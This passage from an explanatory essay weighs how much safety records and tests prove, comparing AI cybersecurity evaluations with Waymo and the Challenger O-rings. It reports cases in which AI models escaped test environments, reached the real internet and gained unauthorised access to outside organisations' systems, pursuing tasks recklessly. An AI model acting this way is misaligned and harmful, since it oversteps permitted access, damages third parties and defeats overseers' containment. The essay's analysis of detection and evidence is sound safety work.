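A model whose success rate on each step rises from 80 to 90 percent will still almost always fail the whole task, but a further gain of less than 10 points is enough for it to succeed most of the time. Real models can retry steps, so their numbers will differ.

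Tests with partial scores gave a better picture of the earlier model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on tasks that involve finding weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14 percent of the easy tasks and 17 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 and 39 percent. Neither model solved any task in the hardest group.

The institute had also tracked the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months in November 2025, and every 4.7 months in February 2026. Like the ratings of chess computers, the length was already rising while the number of complete successes was zero.

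### Break-ins outside the simulation

Some AI models have also broken into real systems. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. On 21 July, OpenAI had reported that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment.

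Anthropic said in September that testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The models were running without the safeguards of released versions, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

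The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a released model would break into a real system during ordinary use. They do make earlier tests without incidents less reassuring, because a model with no outside connection can't attack outside systems, however it would behave if it had one. In these incidents the access was accidental, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

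A record can also look clean because nobody has searched properly for incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed in September. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000. Someone who had checked 1,000 of them at random would have had a 98 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. Imperfect searches weaken a clean record further. If a search detects only a share d of incidents, finding none in n trials limits the true rate to

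3 / (d × n)

The first search found three of the four known incidents. If its true detection rate is 75 percent, a clean result from the same kind of search would support a limit of 4/n instead of 3/n. The true detection rate may be lower, because nobody can count incidents that every search has missed.

### When a good record deserves trust

Defenders of good safety records can fairly reply that few people rely on a count of zero alone. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles across five metropolitan areas with different streets and traffic, and had fewer serious crashes than human drivers in each, although Atlanta's figure is not yet conclusive. When a record stays good through many changes of conditions, it is more reasonable to expect it to stay good through the next one. The record would be most persuasive if conditions had moved gradually towards the suspected threshold, as they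 would have if shuttles had launched at 50, 45 and 40°F before the Challenger accident.

Minor incidents can reveal a fault before it causes a serious accident. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, describes a Waymo recall that followed several reports of cars driving past closed ramps into construction sites. The company could respond to the fault without waiting for a death. Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it might not have revealed a problem at a freeway ramp.

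The damaged O-rings were warnings of the same kind. After the Challenger accident, a committee of the National Academies used them to illustrate how NASA could analyse trends in its flight data. Near-miss reports make a record without disasters more convincing, provided people investigate the reports and the feared disaster would begin in a similar way. A low rate of minor collisions, for example, is weak evidence about the risk of a cyberattack on a whole fleet.

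Safeguards can also improve, so the past record may overstate future risk. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need fresh evidence after each change. In their analysis, combining a clean test with a good record from similar products justified more confidence than either alone, but the gain was modest and fell far short of what the strictest targets require.

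In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever proposed one fixed limit to what tests can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more testing, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that doubts about the test equipment itself would then become more important. Anthropic's misconfigured test environment and the UK institute's setup error were problems of this kind.

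For today's AI systems, the record of everyday use is good evidence about the abilities and safeguards that people have been using. A newly acquired ability has a much shorter record. Suppose a company's models have run for four years without a disaster but became able to cause one only three months ago. Someone with no other information should apply Littlewood and Strigini's formula to those three months, which gives an even chance of avoiding a disaster for the next three. To justify more confidence, the company would need other evidence, such as tests of its safeguards against the new ability.
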